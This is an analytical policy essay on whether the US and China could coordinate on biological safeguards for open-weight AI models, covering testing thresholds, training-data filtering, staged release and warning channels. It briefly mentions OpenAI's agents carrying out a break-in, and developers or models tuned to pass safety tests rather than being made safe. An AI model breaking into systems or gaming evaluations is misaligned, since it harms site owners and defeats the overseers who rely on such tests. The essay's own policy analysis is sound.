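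The agreement would also have to specify which version of a model to test. A test of the released model measures its refusals as well as its knowledge, so a developer could pass by training the model to decline the questions. It would be safer to test a copy that no longer refuses and has had extra training in biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and as Concordia AI and Z.ai now recommend. The agreement would need to set a minimum effort for preparing this copy, such as an amount of computing and a number of specialist hours, because a developer could otherwise make its model look safe by doing the extra training badly.

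Beijing may soon be able to enforce such a threshold by making export licences conditional on the test result. Washington has less power to enforce one. Loke and Casper describe the pre-deployment testing framework in Trump's executive order of 2 June as voluntary. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) calls it voluntary more in name than in practice. If that is right, the framework could work for a handful of large companies that want the government's goodwill, but a start-up that wants attention for its first open-weight model may be harder to persuade.

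Either side could test a released model against the threshold. If a company obeyed the rule by withholding a model, the other side would have nothing to test, and might suspect that the company had never built such a model or had given it to the military. Reporting the withheld model's scores would dispel that suspicion, but it would also reveal the company's progress to a rival.

#### Common tests

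The most modest version of "common tests" is Bessent's exchange of best practices. The two sides could discuss how many questions a good test needs, how to grade the answers, and how to simulate a skilled attacker. They could do this without showing each other any questions, so the exchange would expose few secrets.

The two sides could learn more by testing the same models separately. Suppose CAISI and a Chinese laboratory each wrote private biological questions and put them to the same ten public models, five from each country. If they ranked the models similarly, each would have some reason to trust the other's assessment of a model it had not tested itself. If the Chinese laboratory consistently rated Chinese models as safer than CAISI did, the two could check whether differences in grading or test settings explained the gap before suspecting bad faith.

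The question sets would have to be large enough to make such comparisons reliable. Suppose a model would answer 15% of the questions in each of two equally difficult sets, and each laboratory asks 100 questions. Their results would differ by 10 percentage points or more about 6% of the time by chance alone. With only 30 questions each, the number in CAISI's cyber set, a gap that large would occur more than a third of the time. The two governments could easily mistake such a chance difference for cheating.

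Each laboratory could publish a hash of its question file before the model came out, to show that it hadn't picked the questions after seeing the model's answers. If there was a dispute, a few cleared specialists could check the file against the hash. This would still expose sensitive material, but to far fewer people than publishing the questions would.

China would need to decide who does the testing. Candidates include Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Loke and Casper also mention a leading government-affiliated think tank that evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

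#### Filtering the training data

A promise to filter hazardous biology out of training data may be the easiest for both governments to make, though it is also the hardest to check. It would build on China's AI safety framework, which already calls for excluding sensitive data on biological weapons, and on the work of OpenAI, which says it filtered such material from the training data for gpt-oss.

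The simplest way for a foreign laboratory to look for the effects of data filtering is to ask a downloaded model about the subjects that the developer says it removed. But a low score could mean either that the developer filtered the data or that it trained the model to act ignorant. Further training can help distinguish the two. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models took much longer to acquire the missing knowledge than models whose developers had only suppressed it after pretraining. If a downloaded model became knowledgeable after very little training, it probably had the knowledge already.

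Nobody has publicly shown how well this check would work on a model as large as Kimi K3, which might learn new material quickly even if its developer had filtered the data properly. The check also produces a more dangerous copy of the model, which a laboratory would have to secure and then destroy.

Inspecting the data directly would be more conclusive, but developers would resist. Their choice of data is one of their main trade secrets, and the records could contain evidence for a lawsuit, such as the use of unlicensed books. The records might also show whether a Chinese company had trained its model on Claude's output, as Anthropic alleges. The list of what a developer removed is also sensitive, because an attacker could use it as a reading list.

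As a compromise, developers could publish the overall share of documents removed and the small-model comparison suggested earlier. Outsiders would still have to trust that developers had used the same filter on their flagship models.

#### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model as a hosted service, perhaps then gives the weights to vetted users, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Several Chinese companies already launch the service before publishing the weights, with a gap of two weeks or less in the cases described earlier. An agreement could set a minimum gap and specify what must happen during it.

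The other side could easily check the timing, because launch dates are public. The gap's usefulness depends on its length and on who gets access. Evaluators can run written tests within days, but a trial with people in a laboratory takes months, so two weeks would be too short for one.

During the hosted stage, every question foreign testers send goes through the developer's servers, so a test of biological knowledge on Moonshot's service could show Moonshot, and potentially the Chinese government, what American specialists consider dangerous. Chinese testers would have the same problem with an American service. Testers could keep their questions secret by waiting until the weights are released, but their results would then come too late to affect the release.

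One option is for the developer to give the foreign institute the weights a few weeks early, so that the institute can test the model on its own computers. This would normally give away few secrets, since the developer plans to publish the same file soon. But if the model fails and the developer cancels the release, a rival government would still have a copy of a model that both sides consider too dangerous to publish. Testing it on sealed computers in a third country could avoid this, but the two governments would have to trust whoever ran them.

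Staged release also depends on the websites that distribute models. Loke and Casper report that Chinese companies made 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, an American site that China blocks. If someone leaked a model's weights during the vetted stage, Washington would probably be better able than Beijing to get the main copy taken down. Neither government could do much about copies people had already shared privately.

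#### Warning of a dangerous model or incident

The September agreement already provides for a channel, but the published passages don't define an incident. Much depends on that definition and on who answers at each end, as the investor Stephen Wu told AFP.

VOA asked American specialists what would make the channel work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two sides would then need to agree on what would trigger a notification, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, and assign technical staff to handle it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

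To help prevent biological attacks, a channel would have to carry warnings before any harm has happened, when the only evidence may be a worrying test result, a new way to bypass a widely used model's refusals, or a user whose questions suggest a weapons project. The definition would therefore need to include dangerous findings as well as accidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, suggests one category for accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and another for deliberate attacks using AI. Neither category fits very well when a model gives much more biological help than its developer realised.

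If one government warns the other about an open-weight model, the second can download the model and test the claim, but it can't check whether the first is sharing everything it knows. Hosting companies could then add a classifier or stop offering the model, and DNA suppliers could look more closely at certain orders.

Warnings about people would be harder to share than warnings about models. Anthropic withheld the names and countries of the scientists it caught using Claude for risky work. A government that passed on such a case might reveal how it watches the other side's laboratories, or accuse the other government of running the project. A warning about a model can usually leave all of that out, but it has to describe the weakness, and each side would have to trust the other to help fix it and not to exploit it first. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that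 its durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

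## Whether coordination is worth pursuing

An agreement on biological safeguards would take a lot of officials' time and could expose secrets on both sides, so it is worth pursuing only if it is better than the alternatives. Some writers on open models make arguments that suggest it is already too late for one. Others would rather slow Chinese developers down or put the effort into screening DNA orders. Much of the technology industry worries more about restrictions on open models than about the models themselves.

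These positions overlap. Amodei, for example, wants to keep powerful chips out of China but also thinks Beijing might join a global system of testing.

### The case that it is too late

Pessimists about coordination begin with the safeguards on downloaded models, which Justin Cappos called "effectively meaningless". The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that guardrails like those Anthropic trains into Claude offer little or no defence in an open model. The policy paper *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* adds that nobody has any recourse once the weights are released. If so, governments would be negotiating over refusals that an attacker can remove. Earlier releases will stay available whatever the two governments sign, and a company in France or elsewhere could publish the next one.

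None of these writers concludes that talks with Beijing are pointless. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* proposes American interventions, most of which would apply only if Washington found the risk unacceptable. But the writers' premises could easily lead to the view that an agreement would accomplish nothing.

That step depends on what the agreement covers. Cappos's argument is about safeguards on a copy of a model that someone already has. Governments could instead agree on what a model learns in training or on whether its developer publishes the weights. The models in *Deep Ignorance* that were trained on filtered data resisted far more tampering than models with ordinary safeguards.

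Filtering did little to reduce what gpt-oss knew about biology, as a pessimist can point out, but that is a good reason to demand more thorough filtering than OpenAI's. Withholding weights only delays access until another developer catches up, but the delay is useful if governments use it to prepare. The pessimists are right about refusals, though, so an agreement that covered only the refusal rates of downloadable models would not be worth much diplomatic effort.

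### Influence before release

Supporters of coordination, such as Loke and Casper, can point out that only a few companies matter. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, identifies seven leading Chinese developers. The US and Chinese governments could realistically talk to all seven and their American counterparts.

China's Commerce Ministry has already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, Reuters reported in July 2026. The most restrictive option was barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). The ministry may have been thinking about China's technological lead rather than biology, but a biological agreement would have to influence the same decision.

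Chinese developers also seem to respond to outside tests. Remler reports that when Chinese companies moved to reasoning models, refusal rates on a set of questions about harmful uses of biology fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the drop.

Remler takes the recovery as a sign that the companies adjust safety to match published scores instead of building it in. If he is right, the models may have learned little more than how to pass that test, but publicity still changed how Chinese models handled biological questions, without a treaty or a threat. Regular tests that both governments recognised might do more, especially if they included private questions that developers could not train on.

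In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei wrote that safety testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

Remler calls the people in AI safety who advocate cooperation with Beijing "willfully ignorant" of how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. He points out that the Chinese rules for AI services also require models to reflect socialist values, and that Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined when it uses the term abroad. An American negotiator could therefore win a safety promise that turns out to be mostly about censorship.

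This is a good argument for avoiding broad promises about safety. It is weaker against a narrow agreement on biology, which requires only that the Chinese government want to prevent epidemics. Remler leaves some room for such an agreement by setting aside whatever merits cooperation may have "on narrow technical questions", and how to filter hazardous biology out of training data is clearly one of those questions.

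Some former American officials favour talks even if they produce no agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She says talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going", and that by staying away it would lose the chance to understand and perhaps exploit China's vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read such statements too, which could make a biological working group harder to run. Both sides would need to be candid about where their models are weakest, and they are unlikely to be if each thinks the other came to collect intelligence.

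### Testing and restricting Chinese models

Remler would rather act without Beijing. He argues that Washington pays too much attention to how far Chinese models trail American ones and too little to what the Chinese models can do. A model that can help with a biological weapon is no safer because an American model is better. *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, makes six recommendations. The last column below gives an assessment of how much each would help against biological misuse.

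| Who would act | Recommendation | Likely value for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release | High if it includes a biological test |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Issue alerts and set up a centre where companies share information about threats | Low, since both are about hacking |
| Commerce Department, with other departments and industry | Write testing guidelines for American companies that host Chinese models | Moderate, since hosts could add classifiers |
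| Energy Department | Run classified adversarial tests at the national laboratories | High, since some biological questions are too sensitive to publish |
| State Department | Meet a core group of allies every month | Moderate, since allies could share results |
| Commerce Department | Report twice a year on China's AI industry | Low |

The 72-hour deadline would apply to new model families and important upgrades, and classified findings would follow within 96 hours. Remler thinks CAISI could meet the 72-hour deadline if the department's leaders told it to, and asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year for the work. The deadline is ambitious, since CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Evaluators could test a model on a prepared set of biological questions in three days, but they couldn't run a trial with people.

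Remler's proposed minimum set of tests covers agent hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship but not biology, although his report criticises Chinese developers for not testing for it. An assessment that met only the minimum could repeat the main gap in CAISI's record. It would also come after the weights were public, so it could warn hosting companies and DNA suppliers but not stop the release.

Writing in Just Security in August, Remler set out the next steps. He concedes that a rush to ban Chinese models would fail, because a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded. He also thinks a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He proposes testing the models first, turning the results into standards, and then using them to justify restrictions.

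For the restrictions, Remler suggests using a Commerce Department programme that covers foreign information technology and could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. The department used it in 2024 to ban the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in 2025 to ban a whole category, connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. He thinks test results could determine which models, developers and uses a similar rule would cover.

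Amodei's post contains the best objection to this part of the plan. He writes that banning American businesses from using Chinese models does nothing about biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The ban would not affect an attacker with a private copy. A ban on hosting might even backfire by pushing some users from American hosts, which could monitor them, to private copies.

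Remler would answer that the most important restrictions are those on the next model. He wants tighter controls on chips and action against distillation of American models, and Amodei supports both. Remler cites an Institute for Progress estimate that, without exports of advanced chips to China, the United States would have more than ten times as much computing power as China. The administration has also weighed sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

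Slowing Chinese developers would probably help less with biology than with military competition. Even without Chinese models, an attacker could download Reflection's Beam, which scored nearly as well as GLM-5.2 in virology. Chip controls would therefore give the world much more time only if American companies also held back their most capable weights. In Just Security, Remler proposes standards for any model, American or foreign, but the restrictions he proposes are aimed at China.

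Restrictions also affect how Beijing hears American warnings. In September, the Chinese site Huxiu republished a partial translation of *Red Lines*. The translation's introduction says the alleged threats serve to lobby for suppressing China. In the original, Remler wrote that Chinese systems were increasingly useful for tasks relevant to biological weapons. The translation instead suggests that they may rival American systems in that field. It leaves out the part Chinese developers could have acted on, his complaint that they have few safeguards and don't report biological tests.

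### The defence of open weights

Many companies think the greater mistake would be to restrict open models. On 24 July 2026, eight days after the launch of Kimi K3, Nvidia and 24 other companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Four days earlier, there were reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, though the letter doesn't mention China. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed later. The letter soon had more than 70 signatories, and a later version lists more than 200 companies and other organisations.

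The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. It admits that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open models, many teams can look for weaknesses, and defenders can get tools as capable as the attackers'.

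The signatories' best example is Hugging Face, which turned to open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after Claude's guardrails interfered. If American companies had withheld all capable weights, Hugging Face would have had to rely on Chinese models or persuade Anthropic to make an exception during an emergency.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly, while defence against it would take years even in the best case.

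*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work by a RAND team, supports his fear. The team concluded that biology currently favours attackers. Defenders' one advantage is better access to tools and knowledge through funding, laboratories and open science. Open models could widen that advantage if vaccine researchers make better use of them, or erode it if they give attackers expertise they lacked. The Hugging Face case can't show which effect is larger in biology.

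The signatories could reply that closed models have also protected the public imperfectly. Anthropic's own cases support this, since its classifiers missed or allowed some risky work. The signatories could also say that biologists need models that will answer their questions. That is a good reason to give vetted researchers more access, but a much weaker reason to give everyone the same model.

Amodei and the letter's signatories agree more than much of the argument suggests. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and the signatories support rigorous evaluation. The two sides differ mainly over the burden of proof. Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, while the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". These positions are compatible if a worrying test result counts as a demonstration,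 but if only an actual attack counts, the standard is far too lax for a disease that could spread around the world.

Neither document explains what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test. The United States and China could settle that by agreeing on a threshold, but some signatories would probably call it a premature restriction. They would have less reason to object to an agreement on filtering, which lets companies keep publishing weights. One signatory, EleutherAI, helped produce *Deep Ignorance*.

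### Protection outside the model

RAND's strategy doesn't depend on settling the argument over open weights. Steph Guerra and her colleagues recommend nine measures, covering four kinds of defence. The last column below covers how each would work against someone with a downloaded model that doesn't refuse requests.

| Defence | Example | Against a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Manage access to information | Stronger safeguards, and sensitive data only for vetted scientists | Weak for the model, but still useful for data that isn't public |
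| Keep materials from attackers | Screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | Still works |
| Detect misuse early | Real-time monitoring | Works for steps that leave traces outside the attacker's computer |
| Respond and attribute | Rapid response, and tracing an attack to whoever carried it out | Still works |

This strategy is attractive mainly because most of it works regardless of which model an attacker used or which country the model came from. It also covers attackers whom no model safeguard would stop. Guerra told RAND that early detection and attribution might slow a state with a weapons programme, because a government has to fear being caught. Axios notes that her report also treats epidemic preparation as a deterrent, since an attack that doctors can quickly contain is less worth attempting. Harvard's Belfer Center also plans for more than AI models, and describes biological risks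 as increasingly like a mixture of nuclear and cyber risks.

Safeguards outside the model have weaknesses too. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes an illegal laboratory that police and the FBI raided in a Las Vegas house in January 2026. The same person had run a similar laboratory in California, and the authorities had known of possible Las Vegas connections since 2023, but they found the second site only after a separate tip. Nothing in the account suggests that AI was involved, but the case does suggest that early detection is much weaker in practice than a strategy that relies on it would require.

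AI could also weaken some of these layers, since open-weight models had some success in Reflection's tests at getting a DNA sequence past suppliers' checks. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes practical steps against AI-enabled biological threats as still underdeveloped. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues) summarises a workshop that produced a range of measures, but only preliminary plans for carrying them out.

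Some of the measures, especially limits on biological data that anyone can now use, could also slow research that saves lives. In response, Guerra proposes managed access like that already in place for human genome data, which legitimate scientists can apply to use but others can't browse.

She doesn't claim that any single layer is reliable. If each of the four independently stopped half of all attempts, one in 16 would get through. If the first layer failed completely because capable models without safeguards were everywhere, one in eight would get through, doubling the risk. The real numbers are unknown, and the layers aren't fully independent, because someone skilled enough to get round one may be skilled enough to get round the rest. But the example shows why the first layer still matters when the other three are in place. The other three layers are worth having whether or not an agreement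 with China is likely, and they are the better investment if it is unlikely.

### Where the views part

#### How much today's models help

If current models already give a lot of practical help, the most dangerous releases may have already happened, and the pessimists and RAND have the stronger case. If they give little, an agreement has more left to protect, and the open letter's signatories are more likely to be right about the models people can download now.

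The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) claims that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger work with AI. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people did 2.53 times as well with the model on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, according to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*. An earlier RAND study found that the language models of its time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

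The trial by Hong and colleagues helps explain the difference, because models gave beginners little measurable help in a real laboratory, even though they seem to help people write better plans. This is some evidence that today's uplift is modest for beginners, but it is weaker evidence about people with some training, and the strongest models in that trial are now more than a year old. A laboratory trial of a current open-weight model with its refusals removed would do more to settle the question than another written test.

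#### Who would use a modified model

Safeguards on hosted services are more useful if most would-be attackers never look for alternatives to those services. Remler offers some evidence that convenience matters even to organised groups. Chinese influence operators used American chatbots that OpenAI could monitor and shut down. He thinks the operators chose these chatbots largely because they were free and easy to use, not because there was no open-weight alternative.

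Those operators were writing social media posts, and the usual penalty was a banned account. Someone planning a biological attack would have far more reason to hide. The cases Anthropic reported are mixed evidence, since one group switched to more permissive models and one researcher did not.

All of this evidence comes from people who used a monitored service, because nobody can count those who ran a private model from the start. As a result, it probably makes attackers look more careless than they are. It supports using strong classifiers on both countries' hosted services, but it can't show that open weights are a small part of the problem.

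#### Past releases or future ones

If Guerra is right that AI has yet to cross most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, an agreement could still come in time for most of them, though her wording implies that models have already crossed some. Remler estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by roughly 3 to 12 months over the past two years. If the two governments waited until a closed American model crossed a dangerous threshold, they might have less than a year to negotiate before an open-weight model did the same, so they would do better to agree on the threshold in advance.

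An agreement could be worth pursuing even if it would probably fail. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the most dangerous abilities are still ahead, a 30% chance that the two governments reach an agreement that holds, and a 70% chance that nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. Multiplying these gives about a 13% chance that pursuing an agreement works. These figures are invented, and other people would choose very different ones. Given how much harm an epidemic could do, a 13% chance would justify having a few specialists spend time comparing test methods. It would be much harder to justify giving up chip controls in exchange for an agreement.

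#### Whether Beijing shares the concern

China's AI safety framework names biological weapons, but its binding rules on AI services don't require tests for them.

Remler also cites China's record under the Biological Weapons Convention. The State Department has repeatedly raised concerns about Chinese research with possible military uses, and in 2021 and 2022 Beijing cancelled meetings with the United States related to the convention. These disputes are about the Chinese state's own laboratories, and a government can be secretive about those and still not want terrorists to have the same abilities. But its secrecy would make it harder to share warnings about suspicious researchers, some of whom might work for the state.

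Beijing didn't mention biology in the passages published after the September summit, but the American passage doesn't either, so the omission is weak evidence of indifference. Washington could learn more by asking Beijing to require the filtering of hazardous biology that China's own framework only recommends. A refusal would be informative and would do the United States almost no harm. The request would be more credible if Washington required the same of OpenAI, Meta and Reflection.
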